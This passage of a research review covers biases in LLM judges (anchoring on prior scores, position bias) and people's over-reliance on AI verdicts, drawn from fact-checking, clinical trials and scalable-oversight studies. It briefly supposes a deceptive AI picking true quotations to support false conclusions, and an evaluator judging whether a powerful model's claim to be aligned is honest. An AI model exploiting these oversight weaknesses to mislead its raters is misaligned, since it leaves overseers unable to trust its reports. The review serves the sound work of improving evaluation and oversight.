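Automated pipelines often ask a model to revise an answer until a judge accepts it. If the previous score stays in the prompt, the judge's next verdict is no longer independent of that score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*.

They used GPT-5.2 to write 20 texts of fair to good quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight other models scored the texts from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. Each text stayed the same throughout, but the prompt took one of three forms:

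- **No metadata:** the task, the text and the scoring guide.
- **Revision framing:** the same, plus a note that the text was a revision.
- **Anchored metadata:** the same note, plus an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score".

The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, because a text that had scored 4 would not have come back for revision. They ran every combination of model, text and prompt 100 times at each of four temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave a usable score.

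The table compares the anchored prompt with the prompt that had no metadata.

| Judge | Average change in score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
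| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges scored the same texts lower, two of them only very slightly. The changes in acceptance for the two larger Llama models are within the margin of error. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's interval is wide because its reaction varied a lot from text to text. Scores for code reviews fell the least, by an average of 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects may differ for current judges.

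If a judge anchors on earlier scores, one score that is low by chance can cause a good answer to be rejected. Averaging several scores also helps less, because their errors don't cancel as well as those of independent judges. If each new score moves a quarter of the way toward the previous one, a random 1-point error in the first score adds 0.25 points of error to the second.

The experiment doesn't show that the prior score alone caused the fall, because the anchored prompt also added an attempt number. Kapetanovic and colleagues point this out and say that a future test should include a prompt with an irrelevant number. The judges may also have been reasonable, because nobody told them that the prior score was random, and a low score for a previous attempt would normally be some evidence about the current one.

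### A threshold, or a pull toward the number?

If the judges anchored as people did with the wheel, a prior score of 1 should lower their verdict more than a prior score of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 with one piece of creative writing. GPT-4.1 gave the piece an average score of 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the revision note, and 4.36 with the full metadata.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also recorded the probability that GPT-4.1 gave to each possible first digit of its score. Without metadata, it gave "5" a probability of 93% and "4" a probability of 7%. With metadata, the probability of "4" rose to almost 100%, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They call this a threshold-like response, because the presence of a low prior score matters but its exact value hardly does. Of three Llama models, only the smallest showed a similar response.

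Scores can have decimals, so this analysis would miss a judge's move from 4.6 to 4.2, which doesn't change the first digit.

GPT-4.1 behaved differently on a summary that the researchers used to test remedies. There, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by about 0.27. Suppose the judge gave the prior score a weight of 0.267 and its own opinion the rest. It scored the summary 4.245 without metadata, and the four prior scores averaged 2.475, so its score should have fallen by

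0.267 × (4.245 − 2.475) ≈ 0.47

The actual fall was 0.43. On this text, the number did pull the score toward itself, much as the wheel did with people.

The same model therefore showed both patterns, but on only one text each, so neither result shows how LLM judges behave in general. Teovanović confirmed that in people, the size of the effect depends on the anchor's distance and on whether it is too high or too low. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only low anchors, so they could not test the effect of an inflated prior score, which might worry developers more.

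### Reasoning, warnings and the company data

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two remedies on that summary. One was chain-of-thought, which required GPT-4.1 to reason through each criterion before giving a score. The other was a warning in the prompt to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and notes about revision.

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Change | Effect of one extra point in the prior score |
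|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Neither remedy reduced the total effect, and chain-of-thought made it larger. After the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the new score still fell by about as much as before. The warning also raised scores both with and without metadata. A developer who looked only at the scores with metadata would see them rise from 3.82 to 4.04, enough for acceptance, and might wrongly conclude that the warning had removed the bias.

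The results were better on a task with fixed labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues, who all work at the messaging company Infobip, had 441 cases from a system that checks messaging campaigns against rules. People had labelled each case as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly, and the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to judge those again. It corrected 48 without metadata and 51 with only the revision note. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, it corrected 25, which is 48% fewer than without metadata.

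They planted one of the two wrong labels, chosen at random, in each of the 219 cases the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It gave the planted label in 17 (10.2%) of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without metadata.

The planted label, rather than the attempt number, very probably caused most of the drop in accuracy. Agreement with that label rose by 7.3 percentage points, almost as much as accuracy fell. If the attempt number had only made GPT-4.1 less careful, the extra errors should have split fairly evenly between the two wrong labels.

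With the warning, GPT-4.1 was 74.4% accurate on these 219 cases whether or not a label was planted, and it switched to the planted label in only 4.3% of the cases it had judged correctly. Chain-of-thought brought no clear benefit. It is unclear why the warning worked here and not on the summary, but a specific wrong label may be easier to disregard than a general hint that a text isn't good enough. Deleting the old score is safer than asking the judge to ignore it, as long as the judge doesn't need it.

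### Examples that come with a score

Some prompts give the judge a reference answer and its score, to show what that score means. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the scores that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small give on a scale from 1 to 5.

When the reference answer had a score between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give similar scores to the answers they were judging. This looks like anchoring, though the content of the reference answer may also have influenced them.

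Including a reference answer with full marks in the prompt changed between 35% and 49% of the scores, depending on the judge and the dataset. It also brought the scores closer to those of human raters, more so than reference answers with lower scores did. A good answer shows the judge what to look for, so most of the changes probably came from the judge using it as evidence. Counting every changed score as bias would therefore be a mistaken reason to remove the reference answer, which is one of the more useful parts of the prompt.

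### Position bias and swapping the order

Position bias is a preference for an answer based on the order in which answers are presented. Order affects people's judgments too. Persuasion experiments have sometimes found an advantage for the first argument and sometimes for the last, which is also a concern when people judge debates.

Researchers measure position bias in an LLM judge by showing it the same pair of answers in both orders. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two measures. Position consistency is how often the judge picks the same answer both times. Preference fairness concerns whether the judge favours one position over the other when its two choices differ.

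*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave contradictory judgments on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. A judge choosing at random would do so about half the time, so Llama's figure indicates a strong bias toward one position. The other two figures could include considerable random error.

*BayesJudge* (2026) gives the direction for three judges that compared summaries:

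| Judge | Verdicts that depended on order | Chose the first answer both times | Chose the second answer both times | Other patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always favoured the second answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash leaned the same way much less, and more of its inconsistency looks like noise.

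These figures seem to conflict with the tests of October 2026, in which order had almost no effect on newer LLM judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Newer models are probably less affected by order, since older ones did much worse on the same tests. But the tests used pairs in which one answer was known to be better, and position bias is largest when two answers are close in quality. Answers are often that close when a developer compares several from the same model. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that a difference in length doesn't have the same influence on position bias.

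The usual remedy is to get a verdict in each order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if the two agree and recording a tie if they don't. Another option is to average the two verdicts.

The formula P(choose A) = σ(d + βx) shows what each method achieves. Let A be the better answer, with x = 1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second, so that β now measures the bias toward the first answer. Suppose a judge would pick A 60% of the time if order had no effect, and its random errors in the two orders are independent.

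| Pull of the first position (β) | Picks A, averaged over both orders | Ties | Picks A when both verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| 0.35 | 59.7% | 49.5% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 77.6% | 69.2% |

The last column stays constant because the bias cancels. The odds of choosing A are e^(d+β) in one order and e^(d−β) in the other, and their product is e^(2d), which doesn't contain β. But the bias leaves fewer usable verdicts, and with β = 2, more than three quarters of the pairs end as ties. Averaging also stops the judge from favouring either position, but when the bias is strong, the judge's choices are close to a coin toss.

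Swapping therefore prevents a model from gaining an advantage through its position, but it can't recover the judge's preference between the answers when their order has overridden it. It also doubles the number of judgements needed to compare two answers. Three answers in one prompt can be ordered in six ways, and five can be ordered in 120.

If a developer has many comparisons, a statistical model can estimate the order bias and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method that models order as a variable alongside the quality of each answer. The method then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the corrected verdicts with people's preferences.

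Scoring one answer at a time avoids effects of answer order, but the order of the scoring guide can also affect scores. Li and colleagues listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5. On one dataset, this changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of Qwen3-8B's. GPT-4o's scores matched human scores slightly better with the descending list, so neither order is obviously neutral.

Developers can also train a judge to give the same verdict whichever answer comes first. The survey on reward modelling describes a method that rewards the judge for consistency as well as for correct verdicts. Rewarding consistency alone would work poorly, because a judge could get the full reward by always picking the longer answer.

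## Human over-reliance on an AI assistant's verdict

An AI assistant's verdict can act as an anchor, but it also lets a rater adopt the answer without working through the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines **automation bias** as the tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. For example, a rater who accepts the verdict "accurate" on a false sentence makes an error of commission, while a lawyer who reads only the lines that an AI critic marked risks an error of omission.

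*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines **over-reliance** as failing to correct a wrong AI prediction, and **under-reliance** as failing to accept a right one. Over-reliance in this sense is easy to count, but it includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. In a study by Jain and colleagues, people who checked facts without assistance were wrong on 38.5% of the sentences that the AI also got wrong. There were only two possible verdicts, so nearly all of these mistakes matched the AI's, even though the raters had not seen its verdicts. Jain and colleagues therefore speak of over-reliance only when assisted raters do worse on the AI's errors than unassisted raters do.

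### Telling deference from anchoring and confirmation bias

Anchoring can occur even with a random number, whereas deference means adopting a verdict because of who or what gave it. In confirmation bias, a rater who already expects an answer looks for support for it and reads unclear facts in its favour. A single AI verdict can cause all three, and an experiment that records only the final answer can't separate them.

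*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer, because it compares medical experts' estimates before and after AI advice. The experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They crossed that line to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. The harmful flip rate must be higher, because it excludes cases where the expert's first judgement was wrong. These counts leave out smaller movements toward the AI's figure, which could be anchoring. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

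People may defer to advice of any kind, although the term "automation bias" suggests that they trust machines in particular. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label. The paper also reports a pilot test in which AI agents that interpret medical images did defer differently depending on the stated source. The bias may therefore arise under different conditions in people and models, but the pilot varied the source less cleanly than the human experiment did.

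### Why people defer

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain deference as a choice between effort and accuracy. In a simple version of their account, a rater checks the AI's answer when

(k − a) · V > c

where k is the rater's chance of being right after checking, a is the chance of being right by simply accepting the AI's answer, V is the value of a right answer to the rater, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a right answer earns £1. If the AI is right 75% of the time and checking raises this to 85%, checking is worth 10p. If the AI is right 95% of the time and checking raises this to 97%, it is worth 2p. A better assistant gives the rater less reason to check, although the remaining errors are the ones a developer employs the rater to catch.

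Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five experiments with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer made no difference to over-reliance on easy mazes, but reduced it on hard mazes, where checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Simpler explanations reduced over-reliance more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

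In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) propose instead that people form a general opinion of an AI's competence, then follow or ignore its advice out of habit rather than weighing up each case. They may take an explanation as a sign of competence without reading it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an older review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military to how people divide limited attention.

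If effort is the main cause of over-reliance, people with a stake in the result should defer less to the AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some support for this. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had online workers do tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual kind of work found weak or no evidence of the bias.

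Long experience does not always prevent radiologists from deferring to an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These gaps overstate the harm compared with working alone, because part of each gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave.

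### Sending the AI's uncertain items to people

Jain and colleagues published the largest test on an oversight task in October 2025. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the truth.

The AI rater was a Gemini 1.5 Pro model that the researchers had fine-tuned on examples of human fact-checking. It researched each sentence 50 times. On average, about 33 of those attempts were in the required format, and the most common verdict among them became the rating. The AI's confidence was the share of correctly formatted attempts that agreed with the rating, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 attempts, the confidence was 0.61.

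The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while the 475 online participants who judged them without assistance were right 75.1% of the time. But where the AI's confidence was low, its accuracy fell sharply, and by more than people's did. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

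Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdict on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest. The 280 sentences make up 14.6% of the set, so the humans' 10.8-point advantage on them adds 1.6 points to overall accuracy. The combined verdicts were 89.3% accurate, significantly better than the AI alone. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also gave higher accuracy than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same data on which they measured accuracy, so the gain on new sentences might be a little smaller.

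### Nine forms of assistance

A second wave tested whether the AI could help people rate sentences on which it had low confidence. Ten separate groups of about 72 people rated these sentences. One group worked without the AI's output, and the other nine saw different parts of it. The instructions warned several times that this output could be misleading.

The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the group without assistance. "Evidence" means word-for-word quotations that the AI selected from web pages. Raters always saw these quotations together with the search results.

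| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) | 73.3% (better) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
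| Verdict only | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse | 69.8% (no clear change) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse | No clear change |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% (no clear change) |

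Evidence was the only form of assistance that raised overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Search results alone changed little, perhaps because raters had to find the useful parts themselves.

Reasoning combined with a verdict had the largest effects in both directions. The figures of 86% and 69.8% imply that these raters were right on only about 45% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, some 16 points below people who had worked alone. They gained about 15 points where the AI was right. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the net effect was

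0.605 × 15 − 0.395 × 16 ≈ +3 points

which was not statistically significant. If the same gains and losses held on the full set, where the AI was right 87.7% of the time, the net effect would be about +11 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people do better alone on the easier sentences. But a developer who tested this assistant on a typical mix of sentences could easily conclude that it was a success and never notice the over-reliance.

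Showing raters two opposed outputs removed the over-reliance, but it also removed the benefit of assistance. Raters did about as well as people without assistance whether the AI's majority verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the outputs, which together were twice as long as any other form of assistance. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

The case for evidence is promising but not conclusive. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, and the overall improvement from evidence had a p-value of 0.023. If none of the nine had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value that low. "No clear change" also doesn't rule out harm, since at least one of the declines on the AI's errors only just missed significance. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models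 with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a separate experiment that supports evidence, a question-answering study by Kim and colleagues in which people over-relied less on language-model answers that listed their sources.

The results only partly fit the cost-benefit account. People took longer with every form of assistance than they did alone, so the raters who over-relied were not rushing through the task. They may have read the AI's reasoning and found it convincing. In an additional experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. The bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from about 61% to 67%, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters on those sentences. More effort will usually reveal a wrong answer in a maze, but a plausible argument about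 an unfamiliar fact may still seem right after a lot of checking.

### A wrong verdict can come with good evidence

Jain and colleagues point out a limitation in how they measured over-reliance. They counted the AI as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, even though its quotations may still have been accurate and relevant. For example, the AI might find the right page but misread it. A rater who saw only the quotation could then use it to reach the correct verdict on a sentence where the researchers counted the AI as wrong.

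The 64.0% is therefore an average over sentences with good evidence and sentences with misleading evidence. Suppose that two thirds of the AI's errors came with good quotations, which raised accuracy by 10 points, and the other third came with misleading ones, which lowered it by 12.5 points. The average would be a gain of 2.5 points, matching the reported result and hiding the loss from misleading quotations. Ruling this out would require labeling the quotations as helpful or misleading and comparing raters' accuracy on each kind. This matters most for a deceptive AI, or one that training has rewarded for persuading raters, because it could choose true quotations that support a false conclusion.

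### Practised raters

To combine evidence with hybridization, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings per sentence from 264 people who saw the AI's evidence. The raters' majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using that verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the paper and 3.6 percentage points above the AI alone.

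Some of that gain probably came from practice. People who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join this one, while the 89.3% for hybridization without assistance came from the first wave. In a third wave, with about 471 people per group, unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. They most likely improved through practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Hybridization with these unassisted raters reached 90.3%, even with fewer ratings per sentence, so perhaps half of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% did not come from the evidence.

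The practised raters did not measurably benefit from assistance. Hybridized accuracy was 90.5% with evidence, 89.3% with reasoning and verdicts, and 88.9% when confidence scores were added. On the 280 sentences, individuals who saw everything, including the confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who worked alone, a statistically significant difference. Better raters are right more often on their own, so a correct verdict helps them less often and a wrong one is more likely to replace a correct judgement. A developer who tests an assistant once, on new raters, may keep using it after those raters have improved and it has started to make them less accurate.

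People can also have less to add when the AI is more capable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026, with Jain as lead author) repeated the approach with GPT-5-mini on questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. Hybridization raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing could have added almost nine points. But GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence could not be used to identify those items.

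Xu and colleagues then showed raters the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the items where the AI was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on items the AI got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on items it got wrong. This assistance did not produce measurable over-reliance, but it showed little sign of helping people catch the AI's mistakes.

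### Physicians and planted errors

Online participants have little expertise for judging an AI's advice, so trials with physicians are a useful comparison. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

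Physicians offered error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference averaged 14 points across all six cases (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the planted errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

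The trial shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice, even among physicians trained in AI. It had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have alone. The amount of over-reliance under the stricter definition therefore remains unknown.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of a remedy. In it, 72 physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a 95% interval from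 1.4 to 13.9.

This seems to contradict the finding that confidence scores harmed practised fact-checkers, but the two signals differed. The fact-checkers saw the AI's confidence in its own verdict, on 280 sentences that the researchers had selected because that confidence was low. All the scores lay between 0.5 and 0.62, so they could hardly separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The physicians saw ratings from other models, on a set in which half of the recommendations contained serious errors. A signal is more useful when it varies between cases. In real use, errors would be rarer and subtler than the planted ones, and the three rating models might make the same mistakes as the assistant.

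### Deciding before seeing the advice

**Cognitive forcing** means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. In the best-known version, they make their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested this version and two others, in which participants waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion or saw it only if they clicked a button. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. In the ordinary conditions, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately.

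| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also followed correct suggestions less often. The table's figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on questions where the AI was right. Forcing was therefore a substantial improvement for a developer who needs raters to catch errors, but it brought no clear benefit for one who wants the most correct answers.

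The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a simple delay. When the AI was wrong, people also tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less, which could make forcing hard to keep in place on a paid rating platform. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

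*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do better when they see an AI's analysis of a case before or after giving their own. The trial used 70 US physicians and a customised GPT-4, and those who answered first could revise after seeing the AI's analysis. The physicians scored 75% before any AI help, 82% after revising an initial answer, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

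This is limited evidence against deciding first, because the AI alone scored about as well as either group and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. When advice is usually right, anything that makes people keep their own view tends to lower their accuracy. The trial doesn't show which order better helps physicians catch a bad recommendation. Among the cases that physicians answered first, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12, or about 8%.

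The trial also revealed a problem with the usual setup. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the prompt along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but apparently it didn't. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the cases where the AI had seen them. When Everett and colleagues compared physicians' initial diagnoses with lists the AI had written without seeing any, all three appeared in only 3%. A physician who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may therefore be relying on a repetition of their own first answer. To provide an independent second opinion, the system has to record the AI's analysis before the AI receives the physician's.

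## Confirmation bias when the judge expects an answer

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for an answer one already expects. It can affect a judgement at three points. Take a rater who expects an AI's answer to a legal question to be right:

- **Search.** The rater looks up the rule that the AI cited but doesn't look for exceptions to it.
- **Interpretation.** The rater finds a ruling that could support either side and reads it as supporting the AI.
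- **Weighing.** The rater finds a clear exception but gives it less weight than it deserves.

Expecting an answer is not itself a bias. If an AI is right 75% of the time, a rater has good reason to start with odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. Each new piece of evidence should then change the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the AI is right) / P(evidence if the AI is wrong)

Suppose the rater finds evidence that is four times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. The odds that the AI is right should fall from 3:1 to 3:4, and the rater should reject the answer. A rater who gives contrary evidence half its proper weight (by taking the square root of the ratio) ends up at 3:2 and still accepts it. That rater would reject the answer only if the evidence were more than nine times as likely with the AI wrong.

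Over-reliance can look like confirmation bias, because in both cases the rater accepts a wrong answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026) tries to separate the two in an experiment in which people diagnosed themselves with an AI's help. Participants often changed their answer when the AI disagreed, which deference alone could explain. But their confidence rose after the AI agreed with them and barely fell after it disagreed, which suggests they also gave more weight to agreement. Some of this asymmetry might come from participants who switched to the AI's answer and then felt sure of it.

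In that experiment, the answer people expected was their own. So asking raters to decide before they see the AI's verdict may replace a bias toward the AI's answer with a bias toward their own first guess.

### Implicit consultancy

In open consultancy, an AI chooses an answer and argues for it to a judge. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that a judge can be in much the same position under any protocol. Knowing or guessing what the model has claimed will influence the judge before the protocol starts. They call this an **implicit consultancy effect**.

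Their example is an evaluator who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended. The evaluator can guess what the model will say and knows it is usually right about other things. The evaluator's employer may also hope the answer is yes. A debate judge who guesses which side the model favours has a similar problem.

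Many experiments on consultancy avoid this situation by making the AI argue for the wrong answer half the time, so judges have no reason to expect it to be right. Recchia and colleagues wanted conditions closer to real use, so they showed people the AI's actual answers and told them these were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They did not test what happens when a judge only guesses the answer, so that part of the argument is still a prediction.

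### Questioning an AI that is right three times in four

In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it, and then answered again, without outside sources. (The 2025 paper names GPT-4 as the model when it introduces this study, but GPT-3.5 in the method section.) The researchers had chosen each participant's four questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered three correctly.

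Before questioning the model, half the participants also read two arguments from it, one for each answer. Psychologists had already found that considering the opposite view can reduce confirmation bias.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the AI | 55% |
| Participants afterwards, all | 71% |
| Participants afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
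| The AI alone | 75% |

Talking to the AI helped people, but they would have done better by always accepting its direct answer. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an unplanned comparison they did improve it on the questions the AI got wrong. If the arguments made no difference on the other questions, the four-point gap in the table would mean a gain of about 16 points on those the AI got wrong.

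Participants who read both arguments also moved less toward the AI's answer in general, and the probabilities they gave were somewhat less accurate. When an AI is right 75% of the time, being more cautious about all its answers mostly means trusting correct answers less.

Participants reached the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the AI had argued for the correct answer during the conversation. Another 12 involved apparent slips, outside knowledge or no useful information from the AI. In the other 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Questioning therefore exposed the AI's error in about one in five of the 192 cases. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or one that deceives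 people competently.

### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people web access and more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK and paid them $17.50 per question for 48 questions spread over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that a search would not bring up the originals.

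For each question, participants used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and moved the slider again. They then spent about 20 minutes searching online, without using any AI system, and gave a final probability.

Half of them also received a research guide, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. For example, the answer to one translation problem depended on which of two Lojban words means "cry". The guide suggested looking up both words and marked these checks as high priority.

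The guides did not improve participants' accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. The spread of scores makes a benefit of more than about one percentage point unlikely. In both groups, confidence in the AI's answer rose when people read it and rose again after they had done their research, even when the answer was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues plot that second rise but don't report its size or a separate test of it. Their other results suggest that, without a guide, someone whose slider started at 50% confidence in the AI's answer would finish at about 88% when the answer was right and about 78% when it was wrong. With a guide, the figures would be about 85% and 78%, so the guides made people a little less willing to accept correct answers without making them better at doubting wrong ones.

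The study had two waves. In the first, people with guides did slightly but significantly worse than people without them, at 72% against 74%. The second wave added a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared, but people still became more confident in wrong answers.

### Could something else explain the rise?

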